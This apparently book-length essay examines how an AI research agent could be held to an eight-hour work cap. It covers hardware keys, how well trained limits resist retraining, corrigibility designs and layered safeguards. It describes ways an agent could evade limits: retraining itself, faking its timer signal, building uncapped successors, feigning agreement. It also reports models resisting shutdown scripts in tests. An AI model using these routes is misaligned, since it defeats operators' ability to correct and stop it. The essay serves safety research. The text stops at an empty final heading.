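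Designers can get some of this dependence while keeping the AI digital. A physically unclonable function is a component that turns small, random differences in hardware into a secret key. In one design described by Petrie and Aarne, the key comes from the electrical properties of a mesh in the enclosure wall, so drilling through the wall destroys it. Operators could encrypt the agent's weights with that key and keep a separate master copy for backup and testing. An attacker with advanced equipment might still read the key inside the chip while the device was using it. The master copy would run on any suitable machine, so the operators would have to keep it where the agent couldn't reach it.

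## Can a limit trained into a model survive retraining?

Trained tiredness is stored in the agent's weights, so moving the agent to another machine doesn't remove it, but further training might. A model's tamper resistance is how much retraining it takes to remove a protection. Researchers measure this in tokens of training text or in steps, each of which adjusts the weights once after a small batch of examples.

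Most of this research is about open-weights models. The protections tested are usually refusals of harmful requests, or deliberate gaps in a model's knowledge of subjects such as biological weapons. None of the tests involved a drive like tiredness, so the results apply to such a drive only by analogy.

### Suppressed and absent abilities

A language model acquires most of its abilities in pretraining, the first stage of training, in which it learns from a large amount of text. Developers then fine-tune it to refuse certain requests. Fine-tuning mostly affects when the model uses an ability, and the ability itself stays in the weights. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) quotes an earlier study that described the result as a "wrapper" around what the model can still do.

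A little further training can remove a limit that was trained into a model, even if the new training material has nothing to do with the forbidden subject. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) mentions cases in which training on ten unrelated examples was enough to defeat some of the best methods for making a model "unlearn" dangerous knowledge.

*Distillation Robustifies Unlearning* (Lee, Foote and colleagues, 2025) showed that two models can behave almost identically and still relearn at very different speeds. The researchers trained one small model on English and Korean, and another on English alone. They then trained the bilingual model to copy the English-only model's outputs in both languages until the two nearly matched. A third model, starting from random weights, learned to copy the same outputs.

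Finally, they trained all three models on Korean for 500 steps. The formerly bilingual model recovered its Korean quickly, while the other two learned much more slowly, at about the same rate. Experiments with multiplication and division showed the same pattern. The bilingual model had only suppressed its Korean, whereas the other two had never had any. The models' outputs before the retraining would not have revealed this difference.

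### Training against simulated tampering

*Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (Tamirisa, Bharathi et al., 2024) introduces TAR, a method meant to make a suppressed ability harder to recover. TAR starts with a model that already has an ordinary protection. It simulates an attack by retraining the model for 64 steps, then measures how well the protection held up. It uses the result to make a small change to the original weights, so that the same attack would achieve less. For dangerous knowledge, Tamirisa and colleagues repeated this process 750 times.

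Each change also has to preserve the model's other abilities. In the biosecurity version, training minimised this sum:

4 × (weakness after the simulated attack) + 1 × (damage to ordinary abilities)

The result depended on how weakness was defined. When training pushed the attacked model towards wrong predictions, it learned to disrupt only the first few steps of an attack. Pushing it towards uncertainty instead, so that it assigned equal probability to possible next words, eventually worked for all 64 steps.

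Tamirisa and colleagues tested the biosecurity version with 26 kinds of attack, which by default lasted 500 steps. On four-way multiple-choice questions, where guessing scores 25%, the unprotected model scored 70.5%. The TAR model scored 28.1% before the attacks and averaged 35.2% after them. A model trained with RMU, a widely used unlearning method, scored 31.2% before and averaged 64.9% after. Averaged over three dangerous subjects, TAR lowered the model's general knowledge score by 10.6 percentage points.

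TAR protected refusals much less well. After retraining, attempts to get harmful answers succeeded 63.9% of the time against the TAR model and 72.5% of the time against a model with ordinary refusal training. This weaker result is more relevant to the eight-hour cap because refusal, like tiredness, is a disposition.

Independent tests were also less favourable. In *TamperBench*, Hossain, Tseng and colleagues (2026) tried nine kinds of tampering on 21 models, five of which had special defences. They scored harmfulness from 0 to 1 and counted only attacks that reduced a model's general ability by no more than a tenth. Each model's worst score was above 0.74. TAR lowered the worst score by 0.12, but even before any attack it also lowered the model's score on a general knowledge test from 0.45 to about 0.18.

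### Leaving the knowledge out

O'Brien and colleagues prevented models from learning the dangerous material by filtering out documents about biology that could help someone make a weapon. They then trained models with 6.9 billion parameters on 550 billion tokens. Their strictest filter removed any document containing at least two terms from a list, about 8% of the pretraining documents. A milder version, used late in training, kept those that a small classifier classified as harmless. Filtering took less than 1% of the computing power used for training, and the researchers found no loss of ability in unrelated subjects.

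The filtered models still resisted retraining after 10,000 steps on about 300 million tokens of biology text, more than ten times what earlier defences had withstood. Retraining on ordinary encyclopedia articles didn't restore the knowledge either, although it quickly undid a defence the researchers had added after pretraining.

But 300 million tokens is about 0.055% of the 550 billion used in the original training, and the retraining took about 17 hours on two processors. O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that anyone who can run 100 steps can probably run thousands. They expect good training material to be the greater obstacle. Their biology texts come from a fairly harmless research collection, which also covers chemical security and cybersecurity and cost more than $200,000 to make.

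Filtering also doesn't stop a model from using what it reads later. The filtered models answered biology questions well when the prompt included a passage with the answer, so an agent with a search tool could fill some gaps in its knowledge without retraining.

Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, removed individual words and phrases from training data, using medicine as a harmless substitute for a dangerous subject. Their largest filtered model was only as good at predicting medical text as an unfiltered model trained with one seven-thousandth of the computing power. When they removed whole documents instead, the fraction was about one-thirtieth. Both kinds of filtering worked better on larger models. Filtering was also about ten times as robust to deliberate retraining as a leading unlearning method.

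In *DETER*, probably the strongest result of 2026, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) added active suppression to filtering. After every 50 ordinary pretraining steps, they took one step in the opposite direction on some of the medical documents they had filtered out, which made the model worse at predicting them. They then counted how many tokens of medical text each model had to be trained on to match an unfiltered one.

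| Model size (parameters) | Filtering alone | Filtering, then RMU | Filtering with suppression during pretraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| 113 million | 0.13 million tokens | 0.17 million | 0.39 million |
| 224 million | 0.12 million | 0.17 million | 0.47 million |
| 521 million | 0.12 million | 0.16 million | 1.58 million |
| 1.03 billion | 0.10 million | 0.15 million | 2.09 million |

For the largest model, suppression during pretraining multiplied the necessary retraining by about 20. The model predicted general text almost as well as before, though it did worse on biology, the closest subject to medicine. The protection was still small in absolute terms, because the retraining took only 2.09 million tokens, or 0.010% of the amount used in pretraining.

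Filtering alone failed here after 0.10 million tokens, whereas O'Brien and colleagues' filtered models withstood 300 million. The results probably differ because the two teams measured different things. A model can get better at predicting medical text by learning its vocabulary and style, but it needs particular facts to answer a hard question about viruses. The token counts therefore can't be used to rank methods from different studies.

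### Copying a treated model into a fresh one

Filtering has to happen before pretraining and requires classifying an enormous number of documents. Lee and colleagues propose distillation as a cheaper alternative, in which a new model (the student) learns to reproduce the outputs of an existing one. If developers first suppress an ability in the existing model, its outputs no longer show that ability, so the student can't copy it. In the Korean and arithmetic tests, students made this way relearned the suppressed ability much more slowly than the models they had copied, and in some cases nearly as slowly as a model trained on filtered data.

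Training a student from random weights is expensive, so Lee and colleagues also tried damaging the suppressed model and repairing it by distillation. They calculated the damaged weights as follows:

damaged weights = (1 − α) × suppressed weights + α × β × random noise

With α at 0 nothing changes, and with α and β both at 1 the student starts from scratch. More damage generally made the forbidden ability harder to restore, but the repair took longer. At its strongest setting, the method was as robust as retraining on perfectly filtered data and used 60–80% as much computing power.

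The method did less well on a more realistic task, removing weapons-related knowledge from a model with 2 billion parameters. It slowed relearning but lowered the general knowledge score by 4.88%, and other methods offered a similar trade-off. Lee and colleagues suspect that they did too little repair training, since it used only 0.015% as much text as the original training.

Distillation could also remove a limit that the developers want to keep. Suppose the research agent trained a successor on records of its own work. If none of the records went past the eighth hour, they wouldn't show the agent winding down, and the successor might not learn to do so.

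### Why measured durability can mislead

Developers of defences often report that their defences resist thousands or tens of thousands of retraining steps. A review cited by Hossain and colleagues found that outside testers could confirm resistance to only several hundred. This is partly because a developer must choose a defence before releasing the model, and an attacker can then study the model before choosing how to retrain it.

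Zloczower, Lenga and colleagues (2026), in *A Few Steps Further*, tested what happens if the attacker keeps retraining. They applied six defences to four models and retrained each combination at three speeds, for 72 runs in total. Every run ended with a more harmful model than it started with. On one model, at the fastest speed, all six defended versions finished within 0.013 of the undefended model's harmfulness score. However, one defence kept harmfulness low on one model throughout, and in some runs retraining restored harmful behaviour only by damaging the model's general ability.

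Even an absent ability may be quick to learn. Rosati, Carbo and colleagues (2026), in *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models*, prove this with a model that has a single weight, a. Its input x is either 1 or −1, its output is a × x, and the correct answer is x. When a is 0, the output is always 0 and reveals nothing about the answer. The error is

½(a − 1)²

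At a = 0 this has a slope of −1, so one training step of size 1 moves a to 1, and the model is then always right. It started with no knowledge, but its structure already suited the task.

Rosati and colleagues also re-examined O'Brien and colleagues' models. A model's weights can be rewritten without changing its outputs at all, and some versions learn faster than others. In a short attack of 293 steps, the unfiltered model reached 68.9% accuracy on the questions it was being trained on, and the filtered model reached 58.5%. A rewritten version of the filtered model reached 69.3%, so it was no more resistant to this attack than the unfiltered model.

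On new questions, however, the rewritten model scored 54.0% and the unfiltered model 60.0%, so filtering may still have helped a little. These figures average only three runs of a very short attack. They show that a model can lack an ability and still regain it quickly, but they don't show that filtering is useless.

### Mixing a limit with useful skills

Some defences let the attacker remove the protection but try to make the model useless afterwards. Zloczower and colleagues call this strategy self-destruction. One method, SEAM, adjusts the weights so that changes that make the model more harmful also make it worse at ordinary tasks. Another, CTRAP, simulates a step of harmful retraining and trains the model to break down after it. Both methods tie the limit to the model's other abilities, so that removing it does wider damage, as losing some hunger neurons did in adult mice.

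Designers can also entangle a limit with the rest of the model by spreading it out. *Fool's Gold* (2026) describes a method that repeatedly disables the internal pattern behind a refusal during training, so the model has to learn other ways to refuse. *Gradient Immunity* (2026) suggests fusing a protective component with the calculations next to it, so that an attacker can't remove it without reconstructing or retraining part of the model.

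The evidence that entanglement works is limited. *Fool's Gold* also reviews attacks that defeated several of these defences, and the fusion proposal rests mainly on theory. CTRAP was one of the six defences Zloczower and colleagues tested, and harmfulness rose in all its runs too.

The opposite design is better for an ability that developers want to delete. *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025) presents a training method that directs knowledge of a chosen subject into designated weights, so that it is easier to remove cleanly. If designers stored tiredness in its own weights, an agent with access to the weight file could remove it just as cleanly.

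Entanglement also makes a limit harder for the agent's owners to inspect and adjust. A company that wanted to raise the cap from eight hours to ten might have to retrain the agent and check all its skills again. The company might also accidentally damage the agent during a routine update.

### What this means for trained tiredness

The designers can't protect the eight-hour cap by filtering the training data, because a ninth hour of research requires the same skills as the eighth. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering works for precise knowledge, which comes from a small share of documents, but not for general tendencies such as toxicity or willingness to comply with harmful requests. Other researchers who filtered out toxic text found that the resulting models were sometimes easier to manipulate.

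The designers could try to make the agent unable to exceed the cap. For instance, they could train it only on short records of work, so that it loses track of its task during a long session. But the agent could save its notes and start a new session, much as a new machine in Amazon's service comes with a new timer.

That leaves suppression, possibly combined with entanglement. The designers could simulate attempts to train away the tiredness and adjust the weights to resist them, as TAR does for refusals, though TAR's gain was small. Or they could link the tiredness to a skill the agent needs, such as planning experiments, so that removing it by retraining would make the agent a worse researcher. The agent would then have a reason to leave the tiredness alone. Nobody has shown that such a link would hold for a capable agent.

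Tiredness could also disappear without anyone trying to remove it. Hossain and colleagues found that harmless fine-tuning weakened refusals with little loss of ability. A company that regularly retrains its research agent on new papers should therefore test after each update whether the agent still winds down. Irregular's experiment with a shared model also supports this precaution.

### When the model retrains itself

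The attackers in these studies were people who had the weights and could do what they liked with them. An agent in a company's data centre may not have that access. The company can also defend the model during and after fine-tuning, for example by screening the training data or repairing the model. Hossain and colleagues point out that developers of open-weights models lose these options once they release the weights.

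If the agent did have access, the computing power needed might not stop it. Suppose training the original model cost $100 million. Retraining it on 0.055% as much text, the share that O'Brien and colleagues tested, would cost about $55,000, and 0.010% would cost about $10,000. These shares come from small models and may not hold for large ones. In Glarou and Jaggi's experiment, larger models protected only by filtering needed slightly less retraining than smaller ones.

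The agent could probably find suitable data more easily than someone trying to restore a model's knowledge of weapons. It would need only examples of research continuing when the agent would normally stop, not rare expertise. It might not need to retrain if it could falsify the elapsed-time signal that triggers its tiredness.

Checking the result would be harder. Hossain and colleagues ran 40 trials of each attack on each model and reported the most harmful result that preserved general ability. When they dropped that condition, one model's score on the general knowledge test fell from 59% to 18%. An agent that overwrites its only working copy can't discard a ruined version and try again, as human attackers can.

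The agent would also need to check more than a human attacker does. Someone who wants a harmful model can use a standard test to check that it remains capable. The research agent would also want its successor to have the same goals, and no standard test can confirm that. It could run a retrained copy for nine hours to see whether it kept working, but that wouldn't show whether the copy still cared about the same research.

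## Can an AI be built to keep its limits by choice?

A sealed timer can stop an agent that would rather continue, but only on the machine that contains the timer. Trained tiredness moves with the agent, but retraining may remove it. Some researchers have therefore tried to design an agent that would keep its limits even if it could remove them. Goal preservation would then help the designers, because the agent would protect its limits along with its other goals. So far, every design either leaves a gap or depends on strong assumptions about people or training.

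### What corrigibility requires

A system is corrigible if it accepts correction and restriction by its operators without resisting. Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015), in *Corrigibility*, set four minimum conditions. A corrigible agent must:

- tolerate, and preferably assist, its programmers' attempts to alter it or turn it off
- not try to manipulate or deceive them
- repair safety measures that break, or at least report the damage
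- preserve the programmers' ability to correct it, even as it modifies itself or builds new systems

Without the condition about new systems, an agent could obey its own eight-hour cap and build a successor that has none.

Soares and colleagues studied a small version of the problem, an agent with a shutdown button. They looked for a utility function that would make the agent shut down when somebody presses the button, without giving it a reason to prevent or cause the press. The agent also had to pursue its ordinary goal otherwise, and any successors it built had to obey the button. They found no function that met all these requirements.

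If an agent gains from deceiving its programmers, penalising deception would lead it to look for the closest strategy that the penalty doesn't cover. Soares and colleagues compare such penalties to adding a cooling element to a toaster that burns bread. They would rather build an agent that never has a reason to look for ways around its programmers.

### Paying an agent not to care

Stuart Armstrong, one of the paper's co-authors, had proposed a method called utility indifference. The designers add a compensating amount to the agent's utility whenever a limit applies, so the agent expects to do equally well with or without the limit.

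For the research agent, a day without the cap is worth 24 and a day with it is worth 8:

compensation = 24 − 8 = 16

capped day = 8 + 16 = 24

The compensation is only a number in the agent's utility function, so it doesn't produce more research. If the compensation were 10, a capped day would be worth 18, and the agent would still gain by removing the cap. If it were 20, a capped day would be worth 28, and the agent might misbehave to make its operators impose the cap. At exactly 16, the agent has no reason to do either. If disabling the timer would lower its utility by even 0.1, the agent leaves the timer alone, because 23.9 is less than 24.

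The agent is just as unwilling to give anything up to keep the cap. If the timer breaks and the agent would lose 0.1 by repairing it, the agent doesn't repair it. If it would lose 0.1 by building the cap into a successor, it leaves the cap out. Soares and colleagues proved that this agent would not accept any loss, however small, to make its successors obey.

A penalty on capped days doesn't help. Suppose the designers subtract 1,000 from the value of a capped day if the agent has built an uncapped successor:

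capped day with penalty = 8 − 1,000 = −992

new compensation = 24 − (−992) = 1,016

total = −992 + 1,016 = 24

The compensation grows to cancel the penalty. The designers could penalise the successor on uncapped days too, but the agent would then have a reason to look for something that does a successor's work without fitting the definition of one.

Utility indifference can also lead an agent to manipulate the timing of its limit, which Soares and colleagues call managing the news. Suppose an uncapped day is worth 40 when experiments go well and 8 when they go badly, and both are equally likely, so the average is still 24. If the agent arranges for the cap to apply whenever experiments go badly, every uncapped day is worth 40, and the formula then raises the value of capped days to 40 as well. The agent prefers this arrangement even though it produces no extra research.

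Later work refined the method. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (2017) describes a naive version that calculates the compensation only when the agent reaches the point where people can shut it down. An agent built this way might avoid that point or turn itself into an agent with no shutdown button. *Human Control* (2023) gives conditions under which indifference makes an agent follow shutdown instructions and benefit its user. One condition is that the agent can still obey, no matter what it did earlier, including by stopping any systems it has built. An agent that has released an uncapped successor may not be able to stop it.

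Arbital's *Utility indifference* sets the more ambitious aim of building an AI that wants to preserve its switch even when it can modify itself. *Corrigibility with Utility Preservation* (2019) presents a design meant to achieve this. Its agent has a reason to protect its whole reward function, including the part about shutdown, and to give its successors the same function. The proof assumes, among other things, that the agent's ordinary goal gives it no incentive to manipulate the shutdown button and that its environment doesn't hinder its efforts to keep its successors obedient.

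### An agent that doesn't mind when it stops

Utility indifference requires an exact balance, which any change in the agent's prospects could upset. In *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency*, Thornley (2025) proposes training agents to have no preference about when they stop. POST stands for Preferences Only Between Same-Length Trajectories, where a trajectory is one possible life of the agent, ending in shutdown. In an eight-hour life, such an agent would rather finish 20 experiments than 10. But it has no preference between an eight-hour life and a 24-hour one, however much more it could do in the longer life.

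Having no preference between two things is different from valuing them equally. Someone who likes chocolate chips and values pistachio and mint ice cream equally will choose the mint once it has chocolate chips. Thornley points out that a person with no preference between the two might still choose either, even after the chips are added. A POST agent would likewise have no preference between a shorter and a longer life, however much the longer one was improved.

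Thornley proves that, given some further conditions, the agent will choose as if it couldn't affect its chance of being shut down at any moment. In the simplest version, it adds up how well each option would turn out for each possible stopping time, and ignores how likely those times are. The research agent might face this choice:

| Option | Value if it stops after 8 hours | Value if it stops after 24 hours | Chance of running for 24 hours |
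|---|---|---|---|
| Start work at once | 8 | 24 | 1% |
| Spend an hour disabling the timer | 7 | 23 | 99% |

An agent that maximises expected utility disables the timer, because that option is worth 22.84 on average and starting work at once is worth 8.16. A POST agent starts work at once, because it scores that option at 8 + 24 = 32 and disabling the timer at 7 + 23 = 30. It knows that it could disable the timer, but gives no weight to the longer life it would probably get.

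This indifference can also make the agent reckless. In one of Thornley's examples, an agent can earn its user $1 honestly or steal $2, and it will earn a further $100 if it isn't shut down. The chance of shutdown is 1% if it is honest and 99% if it steals. Honesty therefore earns $100 on average and stealing only $3, but the agent steals because, for any given shutdown time, stealing brings in $1 more. Thornley replies that the agent would at least let people shut it down and retrain it to care about not stealing.

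A POST agent might also edit its own preferences, because its unusual preferences may lead it to accept a series of trades that leaves it worse off. Thornley answers that an agent can avoid some of these losses by making a plan and sticking to it. He also expects self-modification to take a lot of resources. People who might shut the agent down would probably notice the change, since the agent wouldn't use extra resources to hide it from them.

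An exact copy of a POST agent would have the same lack of preference, but the agent might still build something else to resist shutdown on its behalf. In another of Thornley's examples, an agent would build a robot to do this in advance if the robot were free, because it makes a longer life more likely when the agent has had good news. If the robot costs $1, the agent doesn't build it. The protection therefore depends on making such projects expensive.

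For POST to work here, the eight-hour cap would also have to count as a shutdown, and it may not. Thornley defines shutdown as receiving a particular signal, so that his agents will still avoid ordinary damage. A rubbish-collecting robot, for example, will still wait for a gap in the traffic. If the research agent pauses overnight and resumes in the morning, the pause is part of a single life, and the agent could prefer a life with fewer pauses. To prevent this, the designers would have to treat each day's session as a separate life that ends with the shutdown signal. That would be harder to do for a limit on speed or memory, which restricts the agent without stopping it.

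### Training an agent to be neutral

In *Towards Shutdownable Agents*, Cullen, Garland and colleagues (2026) trained agents to behave this way in small grids, where the agents collected coins before a shutdown they could delay by pressing a button. The training reduced an agent's reward for repeatedly choosing the same length of life. For example, if an agent could choose a short or a long life and had chosen the long one twice in a row, it would get 0.9 times the usual reward for choosing it again and about 1.11 times for choosing the short one. The agents couldn't remember their earlier choices, so their best strategy was to choose at random.

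On grids they had never seen, the agents scored 0.75 and 0.77 out of 1 for neutrality, depending on the training method. They collected 74% and 75% of the coins available in the time they had chosen, more than agents trained in the usual way. A language model that answered multiple-choice questions about similar grids scored 0.96 for neutrality and chose the best coin every time. These results show the training can work, but none of the agents had a long-term project or a realistic way to resist shutdown.

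*Revisiting the shutdown problem* objects that this approach imposes a "safety tax" on performance. A neutral agent presses the button only half the time, even when a longer life would let it collect far more coins. Cullen and colleagues accept that their measure of usefulness differs from the total number of coins, but they chose it because an agent that always preferred the longer life might resist shutdown. The research agent could have the same problem before a deadline, because it wouldn't take the trouble to ask for a ninth hour even if its operators would happily give it one.

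The paper also questions whether an agent needs to be neutral. A dog may prefer to eat something disgusting, yet drop it when its owner asks. An agent could likewise prefer to keep working until someone asks it to stop, and then treat the request as evidence that continuing would do harm. But this works only if the agent cares about what people want and thinks they may know something it doesn't.

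### An agent that isn't sure what it should want

Designers could encourage that attitude by making the agent uncertain about its own goals. *The Veto Variable* (2026) traces the idea to the off-switch game of Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, in which a robot can act, switch itself off, or let a human decide. If the robot doesn't know exactly what the human wants, the human's decision gives it useful information, so it has a reason to keep the off switch working.

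Suppose the research agent thinks a ninth hour of work is equally likely to be worth 10 to its operators or −6, perhaps because someone else needs the processor. Working without asking is worth 0.5 × 10 − 0.5 × 6 = 2 on average, and stopping is worth 0. If the agent lets the operators decide, and they always judge correctly, it works only when that helps, which is worth 0.5 × 10 = 5 on average. So it does best by leaving the decision to them.

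Real operators make mistakes, and an agent that is nearly certain has less to learn from them. With the same gains and losses, the agent would defer only if the operators' error rate was below the following levels.

| Agent's confidence that a ninth hour would help | Highest error rate at which it defers |
|---|---|
| 50% | 37.5% |
| 90% | 6.3% |
| 99% | 0.6% |

So an agent could become less willing to accept a limit as it learns more about its operators, or as it becomes overconfident. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) reaches a similar conclusion mathematically. A robot that faces a perfectly rational human never disables its switch, but if the human makes mistakes, the robot has a reason to keep the switch only if it is uncertain about what the human wants.

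*The Oversight Game* (2025) cites a result by Garber and colleagues that even an agent with the right goals may resist shutdown if it knows something its operators don't. Such an agent might be right that a ninth hour would help. But the cap is there partly because the operators can't easily distinguish that agent from one that is wrong and equally confident.

Soares and colleagues raised a deeper objection in 2015, that an agent uncertain about its goals still needs a method for working them out, and the programmers may get that method wrong. They imagine an agent meant to maximise people's inner satisfaction. It might study whether opiates or stimulants work better, and resist anyone who tried to stop it from drugging people. It would be unsure which drug to use, but a programmer's protest wouldn't make it doubt that satisfaction is the right goal.

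### Putting obedience first

Nayebi (2025), in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, drops the requirement of uncertainty and gives the agent five separate scores, in order of priority: deferring to people, preserving access to its off switch, telling the truth, avoiding irreversible effects, and doing its task. The weights are far enough apart that no gain on the task can make up for failing to defer. For example, if a day's research can add at most 24 points, disobeying might subtract 100. Unlike utility indifference, this design has no compensation that grows to cancel the penalty.

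Nayebi proves that such an agent is corrigible in a single round of the off-switch game, and extends the guarantee to agents that create other agents over many rounds. If the system learns the scores with only small errors and plans almost perfectly, the chance of a safety violation stays below a calculable bound. Learning the scores that accurately is difficult. Nayebi acknowledges that a learned score may be wrong in situations the training data didn't cover, and a capable agent whose goal is to get more research done might find such a situation.

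The guarantee also doesn't cover an agent that someone has modified arbitrarily. Nayebi proves that no procedure can determine, for every possible modified agent, whether it will ever stop being corrigible. Checks over a fixed period are possible, so operators might be able to certify a modified agent for that period, but they would have to know that the agent had changed.

Another approach is to make the agent want to stop. In *Shutdown-seeking AI*, Goldstein and Robinson (2024) propose an AI whose only final goal is its own shutdown. Its operators could get it to do research by making shutdown the reward for finishing. It would welcome an eight-hour limit on its running time and might prefer a shorter one. Soares and colleagues had warned that such an agent could cause harm deliberately so that people would turn it off. Goldstein and Robinson argue that designers can overcome this problem,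 and that the agent's attempts to get shut down would give early warning of dangerous abilities.

Cullen and colleagues mention an older proposal, a utility function with a time limit, that suits the eight-hour cap better. If the research agent cared only about results it obtained by the eighth hour, it would have no reason to work a ninth hour or leave a program running overnight. It might still start three copies of itself at nine in the morning, because it would still have a reason to get more done in the time available.

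### Persuading instead of restraining

Designers could also try to justify a limit to an agent with reasons it accepts. In Frankfurt's terms, the agent would then own the limit instead of treating it as an alien force. Yudkowsky made an early case for this in *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (2001), long before he co-wrote *Corrigibility*.

Yudkowsky compares two changes that a programmer might make to an AI. One is a faster sorting method, which an AI that wants to work efficiently will eventually reinvent if somebody deletes it. The other is code that makes the AI believe the sky is green. This may work on a simple system, but a more capable one will notice that the belief conflicts with everything else it knows and correct it. He concludes that a limit will last only if the AI would have chosen it itself.

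If programmers impose a limit that the AI wouldn't choose, he expects them to need a second restriction to protect the first and a third to protect the second, with every improvement in the AI's intelligence becoming a threat. He calls the alternative "unity of will", meaning that the AI and its programmers reach the same decision for the same reasons.

Yudkowsky argues that an AI should judge itself as it would judge any other new and untested system, and recommend the same safeguards for itself. The research agent could apply this reasoning to its cap, which takes away 16 hours of research a day. Suppose the agent thinks there is a 5% chance that its goals are faulty, in which case a night of unsupervised work would do as much harm as losing 400 hours of research. The expected harm of working unsupervised is then 0.05 × 400 = 20 hours a night, which is more than the 16 hours lost to the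 cap, so the cap is worth having.

If testing later reduced the chance of a fault to 2%, the expected harm would be 8 hours, and the agent would stop endorsing the cap. That is reasonable if the tests are good and the operators agree. But an agent with faulty goals may underestimate the chance that they are faulty, and so give up the cap in the case it was meant for.

Yudkowsky also assumed that the AI would already want to be "Friendly", meaning good for people. He has since become far more pessimistic about achieving that. The companion site to *If Anyone Builds It*, his 2025 book with Soares, warns that an AI will decide for itself what counts as a flaw when it fixes its own flaws. Even if engineers instilled some humane goals, the AI might discard them in an afternoon after deciding it preferred others.

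### What developers tell their models

Anthropic now uses some of this approach in training. In January 2026 it published a new constitution for its Claude models. *Claude's Constitution*, by Askell and Carlsmith, is written mainly for Claude and explains the reasons behind its rules. They want Claude to understand those reasons and ideally agree with them. They also believe that unexplained rules can have side effects. A model trained always to recommend professional help, even when that doesn't serve the person, might conclude that it is the kind of system that cares more about protecting itself than about helping.

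The constitution asks Claude not to undermine appropriate human oversight, and ranks this above its other ethical principles for now. Askell and Carlsmith explain that training is imperfect and a model could have bad values without knowing it, so people need to be able to find and correct the problem. This is close to Yudkowsky's argument that an untested AI should recommend safeguards for itself. Askell and Carlsmith hope Claude will agree, but they want it to respect oversight even when it disagrees and is confident in its reasoning.

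OpenAI has a similar document, the Model Spec. *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes it as the company's formal framework for model behaviour. OpenAI argues that people need a clear public account of how AI systems should behave as the systems become more capable and widely used.

In a forum discussion of *Claude’s new constitution*, one commenter reported that several acquaintances preferred OpenAI's approach, which the commenter summed up as making models obey orders. They feared that a model with long-term goals could more easily decide to undermine oversight for the greater good. A model that only follows its current instructions has less reason to do so. The worry also applies to the research agent, because an agent that understands why it has a cap can also conclude that the reason no longer applies.

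### Does an explained limit last longer?

The best reason to explain a limit to an agent is that it could then apply the limit to cases the designers didn't foresee. If the agent knows only that it must stop after eight hours, it may still leave a program running overnight or start copies of itself that work in shifts. If it knows that the operators want time to check its work before it does more, and it shares that aim, it has a reason not to use either workaround.

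Some evidence suggests that explanations affect whether models accept shutdown. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* describes an experiment in which Schlatter and colleagues gave 13 models a series of mathematics problems. Partway through, they warned the models that asking for the next problem would run a shutdown script. The three most capable models, o3, GPT-5 and Grok 4, resisted 88% to 95% of the time. Telling them to allow the shutdown reduced resistance to 2% for o3 and 0% for GPT-5, but only to 72% for Grok 4.

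Researchers at Google DeepMind then told three leading models that they were being shut down so a more capable system could replace them, and the models stopped resisting. They also stopped when the researchers told them exactly how to comply but gave no reason. The resistance may therefore have come more from unclear instructions than from the lack of a reason.

These explanations were also part of the prompt, so the experiment shows how models behave in one session, not how long a trained limit lasts. A better test would train two copies of a model to stop work after eight hours, one with an explanation and one without. Researchers could then give both copies the same further training and count the training steps until each worked past eight hours. They could also give both copies a way around the limit that neither had seen in training. Until someone reports results from tests like these,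 the claim that explained limits last longer is plausible but largely untested.

Even if an agent can be built to agree with its limit, that agreement can only stop the agent from removing it. A person who retrains the weights doesn't need the agent's consent, and fine-tuning for a harmless purpose could weaken the agreement by accident.

### When the agreement isn't real

Miller and colleagues recognised that an agent may do better by pretending to change its goals than by changing them. Asking the research agent whether it accepts the cap would therefore prove little, because a sincere agent and a deceptive one would both say yes.

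The agreement could also be shallow even if the model isn't deceiving anyone. Training on a document about oversight might teach a model to explain the document well, while its behaviour during a long task depends on something else it learned. Thornley argues that developers currently can't reliably check which lesson an agent has learned. He therefore offers POST as a third line of defence, in case developers fail to give an agent the right goals and also fail to make it reliably averse to resisting shutdown. Developers would have to instil POST through training too, so it could fail for some of the same reasons.

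Soares and colleagues think it unwise to build an agent that wants to resist its creators but can't. That is a strong argument against relying on barriers alone, but it leaves open what designers should do when they can't be sure what an agent wants. They can still put a timer in the chip of an agent they have tried to persuade to accept the cap. The timer makes no difference to an agent that really accepts the cap, because it would have stopped anyway. If the agent is only pretending, the timer will still stop it on that chip, though not on another one.

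## How much protection do several safeguards give together?

A designer who doesn't fully trust any single limit can combine several. The research agent could have a timer in its chip, a scheduler in its runtime and trained tiredness. On its usual machine, it would then stop after eight hours if any one of them worked. How much safety this adds depends on whether the three tend to fail at the same time.

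### The arithmetic of layers

Suppose each safeguard fails one time in ten. If they fail independently, so that one failure makes the others no more likely, the chance that all three fail is

0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.001

or one in a thousand. Now suppose that half of each safeguard's failures come from a single cause that defeats all three. That cause is present 5% of the time. When it is absent, each safeguard still fails about 5.3% of the time, which keeps its overall failure rate at one in ten. The chance that all three fail is then

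0.05 + 0.95 × 0.053³ ≈ 0.05

or one in twenty. Each safeguard is as reliable as before, but the combination fails fifty times as often. Adding more safeguards with the same weakness hardly helps.

| Share of failures with a common cause | Chance that three safeguards all fail | Chance that ten safeguards all fail |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 10 billion |
| 1% | 1 in 500 | 1 in 1,000 |
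| 10% | 1 in 93 | 1 in 100 |
| 50% | 1 in 20 | 1 in 20 |
| All | 1 in 10 | 1 in 10 |

In *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, Dung and Mai (2025) conclude that a safeguard with unusual weaknesses can be more useful than a more reliable one with the usual weaknesses. If half of failures have a common cause, adding a fourth safeguard of the same kind leaves the risk at 5%. Adding a fourth safeguard that fails 30% of the time, but for unrelated reasons, cuts the risk to 1.5%.

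These figures assume that safeguards fail by chance, but an agent that wanted to exceed its cap could keep trying. If each attempt had a one-in-a-thousand chance of success, the agent would have a 63% chance of succeeding within 1,000 attempts. But failed attempts can be noticed. If the operators notice half of them and stop the agent when they do, its chance of ever succeeding is about 0.2% with independent safeguards and about 10% with the common cause of failure. It is therefore well worth having safeguards raise an alarm when they block something.

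### What safeguards have in common

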